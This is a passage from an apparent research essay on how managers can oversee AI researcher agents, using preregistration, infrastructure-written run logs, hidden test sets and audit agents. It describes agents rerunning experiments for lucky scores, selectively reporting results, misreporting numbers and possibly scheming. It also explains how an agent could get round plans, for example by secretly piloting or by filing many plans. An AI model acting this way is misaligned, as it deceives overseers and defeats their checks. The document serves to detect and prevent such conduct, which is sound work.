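This benefit depends on the shape of the distribution and can reverse if a few runs score far above the rest. More importantly, the manager has to know that there were ten runs. A manager who couldn't tell whether the score came from a single run or was the best of 100 wouldn't know whether to subtract nothing or more than 3 points. The average of all ten scores would be better still, with a typical error of about 0.4.

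Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, likewise found that when firms or political campaigns use personal data to choose what to tell people, both the senders and their audience can benefit. Whether they do depends partly on how much the senders compete and on whether the audience is wary. Selective reporting is therefore not always harmful, but when it is, readers who don't know about the selection have little protection.

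### Judging the output or the process

Most of these results depend on what the manager knows about how the AI researcher produced its report. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith asks how people could trust AI systems to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which means examining the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which means examining where the work came from. For a physics textbook, the first could involve reading it and checking its claims, and the second could involve considering the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the quality of the peer review.

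Carlsmith argues that in practice people mix the two, often without noticing. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, which is good evidence only if the suspect couldn't have invented such a story. Similarly, a code review that reliably catches innocent mistakes may miss a bug the programmer deliberately hid.

A manager who is impressed by a score of 64% is similarly assuming that nobody trained 100 models to get it. That assumption is less likely to hold when runs take little effort, so the same report is weaker evidence from an AI researcher than from a human one.

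This also complicates Carlsmith's ranking of research by how easy it is to evaluate. He puts work with a clear numerical measure at the easy end, followed by ordinary empirical science, and then conceptual work that people can assess only by thinking about it. That order seems right for judging whether a score went up, but a clear score is also the easiest kind of result to report selectively. Agents in InnovationEval reran training hoping for a lucky score. A score is easy to evaluate only if the evaluator can measure it again or knows how many attempts were made.

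Testing a finished method can be a much stronger check than reading a report about it. In a 2026 study of AI agents that develop training methods to reduce failures such as deception, Anthropic put the agents' best method through a separate behavioural audit and tried it on a model 4.5 times as large, and it remained effective in both tests. A method that scored well only because of one lucky run would probably have failed. But a manager with only a veto can't run such tests, and they can't show whether the agents passed over a method that people would have liked better.

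Process-focused evaluation can examine a sample of projects instead of watching every step. Carlsmith suggests studying how AI systems behave on tasks that people can check to predict how they will behave on tasks that people can't. A company could give its AI researcher some projects with complete records, count how often the reports leave out unfavourable runs, and use that rate to interpret later reports. Carlsmith warns that this approach fails if the AI system deliberately manipulates the evidence. It could also fail without manipulation, because agents that report honestly on an open question may behave differently when they have a score to beat.

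The stakes are highest when the research is about safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a plan in which a company confirms that its agents aren't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and then has them build the safety case for each new generation of agents. The paper argues that the plan could still go catastrophically wrong. Agents that aren't scheming in this sense may still cheat on individual tasks. The final output of the research programme it describes is an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. People who received only that number would have even less to judge than a manager with a two-page report.

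*Automation collapse* describes a similar choice for anyone overseeing an automated research process, who must either work out afterwards what the agents did or have a good reason to trust the entire system. A veto alone doesn't show what the agents did or give a reason to trust the system.

### What the safeguards would have to restore

The theory suggests four conditions under which a manager's decision to accept or reject would have more influence. The table matches each condition with the safeguards most likely to provide it.

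| Condition | What can go wrong without it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The manager knows which runs and analyses exist | An omission may mean a bad result or no result | Complete run log |
| The test and the analysis don't depend on the results | The AI researcher can pick whichever valid result suits its aim | Preregistration |
| The manager can check the claims | A bad proposal can look better than the status quo | Run log for the numbers, replication for the wider claim |
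| Someone with different interests can examine the evidence | Nobody gains by pointing out an omission | Replication by a separate model, with access to the log |

A run log comes closest to restoring the conditions that Grossman and Milgrom assumed, but only if someone reads it or at least counts its entries. Even then, the AI researcher can still choose a lenient test or study only the questions it prefers. Replication can show that a reported effect is real, but it would also confirm the one result that the AI researcher picked out of 300 for its own reasons.

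Unlike the others, preregistration could let the manager override the AI researcher's preference, provided the manager can change the plan and not just approve it. In the data deletion example, a manager who could amend the plan would change 8% to 4%. If the manager could only approve or reject it, the AI researcher would propose 8%, and the manager would face the same choice as before, only earlier.

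## Preregistration: fixing the plan before the results exist

A preregistration is a time-stamped plan that sets out a study's hypothesis, data and analysis before anyone knows the results. Researchers may still depart from the plan, but readers can see that they did.

### The procedure

Suppose the AI researcher has tried nine filters in small pilot runs and wants to know whether the best one really helps. It begins by writing a plan, which has to be exact enough for an outsider to tell whether the finished study followed it. "We will exclude failed runs" isn't exact enough, because it leaves open what to do about two suspiciously low scores. A short plan could look like this:

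| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Models trained on filtered data solve more arithmetic word problems than models trained on our current data. |
| Main outcome | Share of correct answers on the test set. "12.0" counts as correct where the answer key has "12". |
| Test set | 1,000 new problems. The evaluation team wrote them and will release them when all training has finished. |
| Runs and seeds | 30 models with the filter and 30 without. The registry draws the seeds after it receives this plan. |
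| Exclusions | Only runs that stop before the last training step. A run with the next seed on the registry's list replaces each one. Low scores stay in. |
| Analysis | Difference between the two groups' average scores, with a two-sided t-test at the 5% level. The attached script does every calculation. |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 60 completed runs. Nobody scores a model before then. |
| Failure | If the filtered models don't score significantly higher, we will report that the test did not show a benefit and give the confidence interval. |
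| Exploratory analysis | Scores on the 100 hardest problems. |
| Pilot history | 212 runs of nine filters on older problems. We chose this filter because it had the highest average. |

The number of runs comes from a power calculation. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, 30 models per group give about an 84% chance of detecting a true gain of one point, compared with about 66% for 20 per group.

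Next, the AI researcher files the plan with a third party, such as a public registry or, for confidential work, an outside auditor. The third party records when the plan was filed and keeps a copy that neither the company nor the AI researcher can edit. A plan kept only in a project folder gives much weaker assurance, since an agent that can write to the folder can also rewrite the plan.

The registry draws the seeds only after the plan is fixed, and the evaluation team holds back the problems until training is over. Finally, someone compares the report with the plan line by line, checking that every planned outcome appears in its planned role and that the report labels anything new as new. The AI researcher can fix a bug in the marking script, provided the report mentions the change and the reason for it.

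This plan permits only one of the 243 defensible analyses of the filter experiment. The p-value therefore has its usual meaning again, because the AI researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

But a plan can commit the AI researcher to a bad test. The researcher could name raw web text as the comparison and follow that plan perfectly. The success rule can also be too lenient, as some of Claude Code's were in the immigration study. Registering such a rule would stop the researcher from replacing it later, but someone else has to judge whether it is strict enough.

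### Accepting a study before its results

Some journals have built that judgement into peer review through Registered Reports, in which researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and the journal then rejects the proposal or promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers carry it out as agreed. Reviewers check the paper again once it is finished. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe this as a remedy for several reporting and publication biases, but not a universal solution to irreproducibility.

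A company could do the same. The manager would read the plan for the filter study, perhaps demand larger models or a better baseline, and then promise to accept the finished report as valid work. A well-run study with a negative result would then count as a success for the AI researcher, and the manager would have no obligation to adopt the filter.

Preregistration makes selective reporting easier to detect, and accepting a study before its results exist also removes much of the reason for it. Epoch's agents kept rerunning their training when only a higher score counted as success, but an AI researcher whose study the manager has already accepted gains nothing from another rerun.

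Preregistration also makes the manager's judgement easier. They can ask whether they would believe a negative result from this design, and if they wouldn't, a positive one shouldn't convince them either. This is hard to judge impartially after the results are in, because an attractive result makes the design look better. The manager still has to be able to amend the plan, since otherwise the AI researcher keeps the advantage of making the only proposal.

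### Evidence from human research

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered with ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000, before their results were published.

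Registration could have caused the drop by preventing investigators from choosing the primary outcome after seeing the results. They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to make one of those measures the primary outcome, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

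But the comparison can't establish that registration was the cause. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge this, but they doubt some of the other explanations. For example, placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods. They take other explanations more seriously, including better routine care, which is harder for a new treatment to improve on, and the institute's closer involvement in designing the trials.

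According to the start years that Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so investigators can't have registered them on ClinicalTrials.gov until after they had started. Registering before publication could still have kept the investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have shaped the trials' original design.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

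In this comparison, the researchers chose the format themselves. Those who expected a negative result had more to gain from a promise of publication, and they may have tested riskier hypotheses, so the whole 52-point gap can't be attributed to the format. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that less publication bias and fewer false positives contributed to the gap. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to compare Registered Reports with closely matched ordinary papers. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it can't control for what researchers expected to find.

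The 96% rate of positive results is suspicious whatever the reasons for the lower rate in Registered Reports. If every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of tests would come out positive. A rate of 96% would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and power to be nearly perfect, so some selection must have taken place.

Registering a plan doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol or, if no pre-trial protocol was public, with its registry entry. If a paper declared a change to an outcome, they counted that outcome as correctly reported.

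The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

*COMPare* had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether or how much registration improved reporting. The team also did not judge why investigators had switched outcomes. An earlier review they cite gives some indication of why. In the eight studies that examined this, switching favoured significant results in about half the trials.

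All three studies fit the view that plans reduce selective reporting when people enforce them, but none proves it. Enforcement was weak in medicine. Checking one trial took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours, and editors often declined to act. In a company, a program can compare a structured report with a structured plan in seconds, and the manager can refuse to read any report that fails the comparison.

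### What changes when experiments are cheap

An AI researcher that trains small models can secretly run an experiment, see the result and then register a plan for the same experiment, which clinical trial investigators could hardly do.

Suppose none of the nine filters works, but one looked good in the pilot runs. The AI researcher writes a plan to test that filter with the same seeds and problems. It already knows the result, because the same program with the same inputs will give nearly the same scores. The plan is time-stamped before the official runs, and the report matches it, so a checker would find nothing wrong. But if the plan requires new seeds and new problems, the useless filter has only a 5% chance of passing.

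The AI researcher could also file many plans and report the result of only one, and that report would again match its plan. If it files 20 plans, each to test a different useless filter on fresh data, the chance that at least one test gives a significant result is 64%, the same as without any plans.

An experiment on a language model may take half a minute and cost a dollar, so the economist John Horton and his colleagues have questioned whether preregistering one has any benefit. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the low cost is a reason to preregister. High costs used to limit how many versions of an experiment people tried, she says, and a plan can now provide that restraint. She points out that researchers who pool existing studies already register their plans, even though reanalysing published results costs almost nothing.

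Vaccaro proposes to address secret pilot runs by requiring researchers to disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried. This helps when an AI researcher is honest but would otherwise have no reason to mention the pilots. A dishonest or careless one could still leave some out, and only a complete run log would reveal the omission.

The obvious remedy for multiple plans is a public list of all plans and their outcomes. Existing registries partly do this. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after a waiting period. But an agent could easily write 20 plans different enough to pass a duplicate check, so a company would do better to number every plan its agents file and require a result for each. A manager who saw that the filter report came from plan 14 of 20 could then divide the significance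 threshold by 20.

### Extra choices in experiments on AI agents

The subjects of an AI researcher's experiments are often language models themselves, and these experiments involve choices that a plan for a clinical trial never has to mention. Vaccaro is concerned with studies in which AI agents take the place of human participants, but her list applies to most evaluations of models. A plan should fix at least the following:

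- the exact version of each model and the date of access, since a provider can change a model without changing its name
- the complete prompts, word for word, including any examples
- settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and limits on tokens, turns and tool calls
- what to do with refusals, unreadable answers and failed requests
- the number of answers per condition and the way to combine them
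- the version and prompt of any model that grades the answers

To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. She combined nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed a stronger effect than is typical in people, some showed none, and in some the estimates moved away from the anchor. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed the human pattern and presented them as a robustness check.

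A plan can guard against selective reporting by listing every version in advance and requiring researchers to report the results of each. Results from three models named beforehand and reported in full are much better evidence than results from three picked out of six afterwards.

### Keeping data away from the AI researcher

Confirmatory data are safest when the AI researcher has never had access to them. Restricting access is easier with an agent than with a person, because a company can control which files an agent opens. Public data are less safe because the underlying model may remember them from training, as some agents did with the football referee findings. The evaluation team in the sample plan therefore writes new problems.

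The plan needs new training runs as well as new problems. A model that trained well because of a lucky seed will also do well on problems it has never seen, even if the filter had no effect.

A sealed test set also works only once, because after the AI researcher has seen the scores, it can adjust its next method to suit those particular problems. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which allows hidden data to be used many times by limiting what each answer reveals.

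Suppose the AI researcher has 10,000 practice problems and the company keeps another 10,000 hidden. The AI researcher submits a model, and a program scores it on both sets.

- If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points, the program returns the practice score. The AI researcher already knew this number, so it learns only that the hidden score is close.
- If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden score with some random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

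The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that the AI researcher can't work out the hidden score by submitting slightly different models.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which 10,000 random variables had no connection to a yes-or-no label, so no method could predict the label correctly more than half the time. The simulated analyst used the hidden data to check which variables seemed to predict the label, combined 500 of them, and then tested the combination on the same hidden data, where its apparent accuracy was over 63%. When the analyst used the hidden data only through Thresholdout, the estimate was accurate to within the 4-point threshold.

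In theory, the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them use up any of the budget. But answering 1,000 questions to within 5 points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence, would take nearly 70 million hidden problems under the constants in the proof. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and their own experiment used 10,000 hidden examples and looser settings.

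The threshold is the bigger problem for the filter. The invented report claimed a gain of 3 points, and an answer that may be off by 4 points can't confirm it. A reusable hidden set is better suited to catching large flukes while the AI researcher is still exploring, but the final test of a small effect needs fresh problems.

### Confirming the result on a model that doesn't exist yet

Sometimes a language model is the measuring instrument. For example, the AI researcher might use one to give partial credit for correct working. As long as the researcher had access to the grader, it could keep trying different grading prompts until one favoured the filter.

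Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released. Researchers cannot tune their prompts to that model before registering because it is not yet available.

They tested this on two tasks where the right answer was known. In one, a language model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and the team assumed that none were. In the other, it compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. The team tried 11 configurations, with different prompts, settings and groupings of items, on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration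 as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

Most hacks did not carry over to the next model. In the review task 17 of 23 failed (74%), and in the diary task 32 of 44 did (73%). The team registered their study in March 2026, before six of the 20 models came out. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the last model before registration failed on the first model after it.

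The diary figure is less impressive than it looks. With 100 pairs, a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of apparent hacks would disappear on the next model even if the configurations had no influence. Only two combinations of model and configuration reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. The diary task therefore mainly shows that lucky results tend not to recur in a fresh test, which is useful but could be shown without a new model. The review task is better evidence that a prompt tuned to one model often fails on another, because the correct rate in that task was zero.

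Waiting for a new model doesn't help unless the researcher also commits to a procedure. On four of the six later models, at least one of the 11 configurations still gave the desired result, so a researcher who could try them all and report the best would usually have succeeded.

The delay is short at the moment. Between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. In a simulation where the diary days really differed, testing the next model detected the differences about as often as testing the same model again. But the method only covers work in which a language model produces or judges the data. The manager couldn't use it to check whether the 60 training runs in the filter study were sound.

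### Leaving room for exploration

A common objection to preregistration is that discoveries can't be planned. An AI researcher may notice something unexpected in the results, such as a gain on only the hardest problems, and forbidding the researcher to look further would be foolish.

Preregistration allows this, but requires the AI researcher to separate exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses, from confirmatory work, which tests them. It can search freely in the exploratory phase if it labels its findings as exploratory. If the gain on the hardest problems seems worth pursuing, the researcher writes a new plan and tests the gain with new models and new hard problems. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends a similar division, with one part of the data for generating hypotheses and a protected part for confirming them before publication.

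Plans can also allow for some surprises. Vaccaro's example is a plan to switch to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. The choice of questions then depends on the pilot data, but researchers set the rule for making it before they see that data.

The second test takes little work compared with the search. In the earlier calculation, an AI researcher tested each of 1,000 hypotheses ten times and reported 461 successes, of which only 100 were real. Suppose it now runs one preregistered test of each success on fresh data, with 80% power and a 5% threshold. About 80 of the 100 real effects and about 18 of the 361 false ones pass. This raises the share of successes that are real from 22% to 82% and adds 461 tests to the original 10,000.

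That is also better than the 64% that the AI researcher would have achieved by testing every hypothesis once without exploring. The drawback is that about 20 real effects fail the second test. The company could retest some of them under a new plan, as long as it discloses the first failure in the next report.

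## Complete experiment logs

A preregistered plan is useful only if someone can compare it with what the AI researcher did. The sample plan declared 212 pilot runs of nine filters, and a manager with only the plan and the report couldn't check that number. They could check it against a run log, in which the computing infrastructure, not the AI researcher, records every run.

### What the log contains

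The computing cluster opens an entry for each job at launch, before anyone knows how the job will turn out, so crashed and abandoned runs have entries too. An entry for one training run could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Run 273, launched by the AI researcher on 4 March at 02:14 |
| Configuration | Small model, filter 14, 20,000 training steps |
| Random seed | 90417 |
| Code version | Identifier of the exact version of the training code |
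| Data | Identifiers of the training data and the test problems |
| Output | The saved model, its 1,000 answers and its accuracy (62.9%) |
| Cost | 5 GPU hours |
| Outcome | Completed |

Analyses need log entries too, because many choices that affect a result come after training. A script that compares two groups of models is also a job, and its entry lists the runs compared, the script's settings and the p-value.

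The infrastructure has to write the log, because an AI researcher that compiled the list of experiments itself could leave some out, just as it could in a report.

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes an append-only log, where programs can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. If a later check refutes a claim, the log keeps the claim's entry and gains one for the refutation. Yin and colleagues also want entries for rejected candidates, because otherwise negative results and failed replications disappear from the record.

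Yin and colleagues argue that existing tools don't directly connect a sentence in the report with the measurement behind it. Tracing software records every call to a language model, and experiment trackers record every run and its scores. In their example, an agent writes that a method improves accuracy by 4.2 points, although its experiments showed a smaller gain or none. A reviewer with only the record of calls might have to search through hundreds of events to discover this. Yin and colleagues would instead give each claim its own entry, with a link to the exact value it relies on and the result of any check. *Beyond fabrication* points out that they describe the checking program but do not build or evaluate it.

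### From 440 jobs to one claim

Suppose a new report on the filters makes a much stronger claim than the first one. It states that filter 14 raised accuracy from 61.0% to 62.5%, based on 20 models with the filter and 20 without (p = 0.0008). The manager gives the log to a checker, who could be a colleague with a few scripts.

The log lists 440 training jobs, but the report mentions only 40. The AI researcher trained 20 models without a filter and 20 with each of 20 filters, and another 20 jobs crashed or were cut short. The log also lists 200 statistical tests, ten for each filter, with different marking rules and exclusions.

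The 40 reported runs took 5 GPU hours each, or 200 hours in total. The entries in the log add up to 2,160 hours, so the report covers about 9% of the logged computing time. The checker also compares the log with the cluster's bill, which comes from a separate system, and finds that they match. If the bill had been for 2,400 hours, the log would have been missing 240 hours of work, enough for 48 more runs. Comparing the log with the bill is a good way to find missing training runs but a poor way to find missing analyses, because a statistical test takes seconds and 200 of them barely change the bill.

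With 200 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00025, and the reported p-value of 0.0008 fails. But the ten tests of a given filter all use the same models, so they don't give the AI researcher ten separate chances. If they always agreed, there would in effect be only 20 tests, the threshold would be 0.0025, and the result would pass. The checker can count the entries with a script, but has to judge how many separate attempts they represent.

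The checker looks up the job that produced each figure in the report. The 62.5% came from a scoring job that accepted "12.0" where the answer key has "12", and the 61.0% came from one that rejected it. Under the lenient rule, the unfiltered models averaged 61.6%, so the gain shrinks to 0.9 points. With the usual standard deviation of 1.3 points, the p-value rises to about 0.035, which fails both thresholds. The checker therefore no longer has to settle how many tests there were.

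*RIDAR* (2026) describes a system for auditing research agents and distinguishes three problems that tracing can uncover. An agent has misreported its work if the work happened but the records contradict its description. It has fabricated a result if there is no record of the work. It has overstated a result if the records neither support nor contradict the claim. The mismatched marking rules are a case of misreporting, whether or not the AI researcher noticed them.

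**Sampling the unreported runs.** When asked about the other 400 jobs, the AI researcher says that most were technical trials. The outcome field doesn't show whether this is true, since a technical trial can also finish normally. The checker therefore opens 30 of the 400 jobs at random and finds that in 28 of them the AI researcher trained a model in full and compared its score with the unfiltered models' scores. With 95% confidence, more than 300 of the 400 jobs were real attempts. The checker has to pick the 30 jobs, because if the AI researcher picked them, it would again be selecting what to report.

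A sample of 30 is enough to detect common problems but not rare ones. If 10% of the unreported runs had a particular fault, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% had it, the chance would be about 26%.

If all 20 filters were useless and the tests were independent, at least one would produce a p-value of 0.035 or lower about half the time. Filter 14 may still be useful, but the manager should ask for a preregistered test with new models before adopting it.

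### How much an AI judge finds in the logs

The checker in the example made no mistakes. Luo and colleagues measured how well a language model does a similar job. They used research projects from the two systems whose selection of results they had studied, and tested the model on four flaws: choosing easy datasets, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of performance, and picking results by their test scores. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They gave the model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

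| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code | Flawed projects caught with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data in training | 45.5% | 80% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Picking by test score | 53.5% | 70% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74% | 78% | 30% |

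From the paper alone, the judge did no better than chance overall. The manager is in much the same position, because a paper about the best of five versions looks like a paper about the only version. With the logs and code, the judge caught 67 of the 100 projects that had picked results by test score, up from 32, while its false alarms rose only from 25 to 27.

It still missed a third of those projects, and its false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than the table suggests. Suppose researchers had picked results by test score in 100 of 1,000 projects. The judge would flag 67 of those 100, but also 243 of the 900 sound projects, so nearly four in five warnings would be false. A warning is a good reason to open the log, but a manager who rejected every flagged report would mostly reject sound work.

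The judge had an easier task than a real checker in one respect, because it was given separate instructions for each flaw and so knew what to look for. Some flaws, such as leaked test data, rarely or never occurred naturally, so Luo and colleagues inserted them into existing projects and edited the logs to match. The judge was a small, fast model from 2025, and current models would probably do better. The judge received the logs and code together, so the figures don't separate the benefit of the logs from that of the code.

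### Numbers from the wrong run

Tracing a number to its source is hard because a project's files can contain thousands of numbers. *Beyond fabrication* examined this in 18 of the agent-written papers from *Into the Unknown*. Its team searched the agent's files for the source of each of 256 numbers, then labelled the numbers by hand.

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files contain this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
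| The value belongs to a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| The files contain no source for the value | 6 |
| The number is a setting or an extraction error, not a result | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values from the wrong place. That share falls to 81% after correcting for the team's oversampling of numbers that its tracing tool could verify. Some of the errors resemble selective reporting. For example, one paper reported the result of a single seed as the average of three. Others look like mix-ups, such as a running time of 1.57 seconds that one paper reported as a multiplier of 1.57. The six numbers without a source weren't necessarily invented, because an agent may have calculated a value and not saved it.

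The obvious automatic check searches the files for each reported number and accepts it if it appears anywhere. Depending on the sample, this check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. In one project, the paper presented the value 0.1000 as a result. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

The tool in *Beyond fabrication* is stricter and works in three steps:

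1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the label of each entry.
3. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered numbers, to see how easily a wrong value would find a match.

The tool certifies a number only if the labels match well enough and no altered number matches equally well. For instance, it certified a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits because a file contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits".

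Of the 211 numbers that were real claims, the tool certified 85, and 78 of those (92%) were correct. It left the other 126 undecided. Of these, 80 had a proper source, so a manager who treated "not certified" as "false" would usually be wrong. After correction for the oversampling, the tool covered only 23% of claims.

The team gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, which recognised 95% of the properly sourced numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. The two methods work better together. Both accepted 52 of the 129 claims that the team had not used for tuning, and 51 of those 52 were correct. *Beyond fabrication* suggests letting the tool certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

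The team ran the tool on 99 papers from the benchmark. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8% to 17% in the other seven agents' papers. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged only 14%, although the benchmark's AI judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The judge may have rated it so highly because it checked only two or three groups of headline numbers per paper, and Opus 5.5 got most of those right. Astra's average comes from just four papers, so the exact ranking isn't reliable. But the gap between Opus 5.5's two ratings is a reason to trace some numbers from the middle of a report as well as those in its summary.

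These results come from one benchmark, and members of the research team did the labelling. The agents had also written the result files themselves. A log that recorded the run identifier for every output would make tracing much easier. It would help even more if a program copied the numbers from the log into the report, as *Beyond fabrication* recommends, instead of the AI researcher retyping them.

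Tracing can't replace counting the attempts, because even the best of 100 runs has a proper source.

### Who reads the log

According to AI as Normal Technology, Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the logs of the two projects they followed, an average of more than fifty hours per project. At that rate, a company whose agents finished 20 such projects a week would need at least 25 people reading logs full-time.

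Most of the checks in the filter example take far less time. Scripts can count jobs, add up GPU hours and adjust the threshold in seconds, and opening 30 runs might take an afternoon. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know why the agents' research had failed, which requires following the reasoning from one experiment to the next. A company could run the scripts on every project and reserve close reading for important decisions and for reports that the scripts flag.

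It could also have AI agents do much of the reading. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that saves a checkpoint at every action, so people can return the project to any earlier state. Separate "audit agents" can access all the checkpoints, code and logs. A scientist can ask them why the system ran an analysis or what evidence supports a claim, and have them repeat the calculation.

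According to Queen and colleagues, scientists working with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the material by hand. The agents also found that the system had accessed test data while developing a model. The team identified the round of research where this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the system's restrictions and repeated the work. Without the checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project.

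The system's own developers reported the 14-fold difference, and a ratio that large can arise when the manual reviewers find very little. Some of the other tests used errors they had inserted into the record or its claims. An audit agent can find an inserted error because it contradicts something in the record. A report that leaves out 19 filters may not contradict anything, so an audit agent might miss the omission unless someone asks it how many filters there were.

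A summary of the log can also hide the selection that the log was supposed to expose. Suppose the manager asks a language model to condense the 440 jobs into one page, and the model writes that the AI researcher "ran 40 main experiments, along with exploratory runs and technical trials". This is accurate, but the manager still doesn't know about the other 19 filters. If the summariser is a copy of the AI researcher, it may well treat the same runs as unimportant.

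The AI researcher's own notes can also influence an auditor. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an agent that checks submitted papers with the help of declarations from their authors. The agent explicitly used those declarations to plan its investigation for 37 of 39 results in ten papers. In one case, all three audits that had a complete checklist from the authors cited an estimate of the running time and skipped the full computation because it would have exceeded the 30-minute limit. Skipping it was sensible, but it meant that information from the authors determined what the agent left unchecked. The paper warns that a checklist can lead the agent to overlook problems.

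The manager can avoid most of this by deciding in advance what every summary must include, such as the number of jobs, tests and filters, the total GPU hours and the share that the report mentions. An ordinary program can calculate these because they require no judgment about what is important. A language model can then help with open questions, preferably before it reads the AI researcher's explanation, and a person can read a few random entries in full.

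### What even a complete log lacks

A log contains only the experiments the AI researcher ran. In the earlier example with 300 experiments, the log would give the manager more influence by showing all 30 acceptable results instead of only the one in the report. But if the AI researcher had never tested whether removing half the duplicates works better than removing all of them, the log would have no entry for that test. To notice the gap, the manager would need their own list of questions to compare with the log.

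The log also doesn't show which runs were attempts at the same claim. In the filter example this was the difference between 20 tests and 200, and in real projects it is harder to tell which runs belong together. Suppose the AI researcher finds a bug after six low-scoring runs, fixes it and starts again. The six runs might be worthless, in which case they shouldn't count as attempts. But if the AI researcher only looks for bugs after low scores, ignoring those runs would hide the selection the checker is looking for. The times in the log help a little, because they show whether the fix came before or after the scores. It would help more if the AI researcher had to state the purpose of each run before launching it.

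Some choices leave almost no trace in an experiment log. If an AI researcher looked at the average scores of 20 filters, picked the highest and ran one statistical test on it, the log would contain only that test. A checker who counted tests would apply no correction for multiple comparisons, although the AI researcher had in effect compared 20 filters. The count therefore has to include every option whose results the AI researcher saw before choosing.

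A report can match its records and still be poor research. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that compared a machine-written report's parameter values, measurements and code names with the underlying files and found no substantive mismatch. According to the paper, this result doesn't replace a separate audit of the report's claims or make up for incomplete comparisons between the system's components.

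### Confidentiality and what to require

Within a company, the manager can usually get permission to see the log. Permission is harder for outsiders to get, because a log may contain trade secrets, personal data or details of unreleased models.

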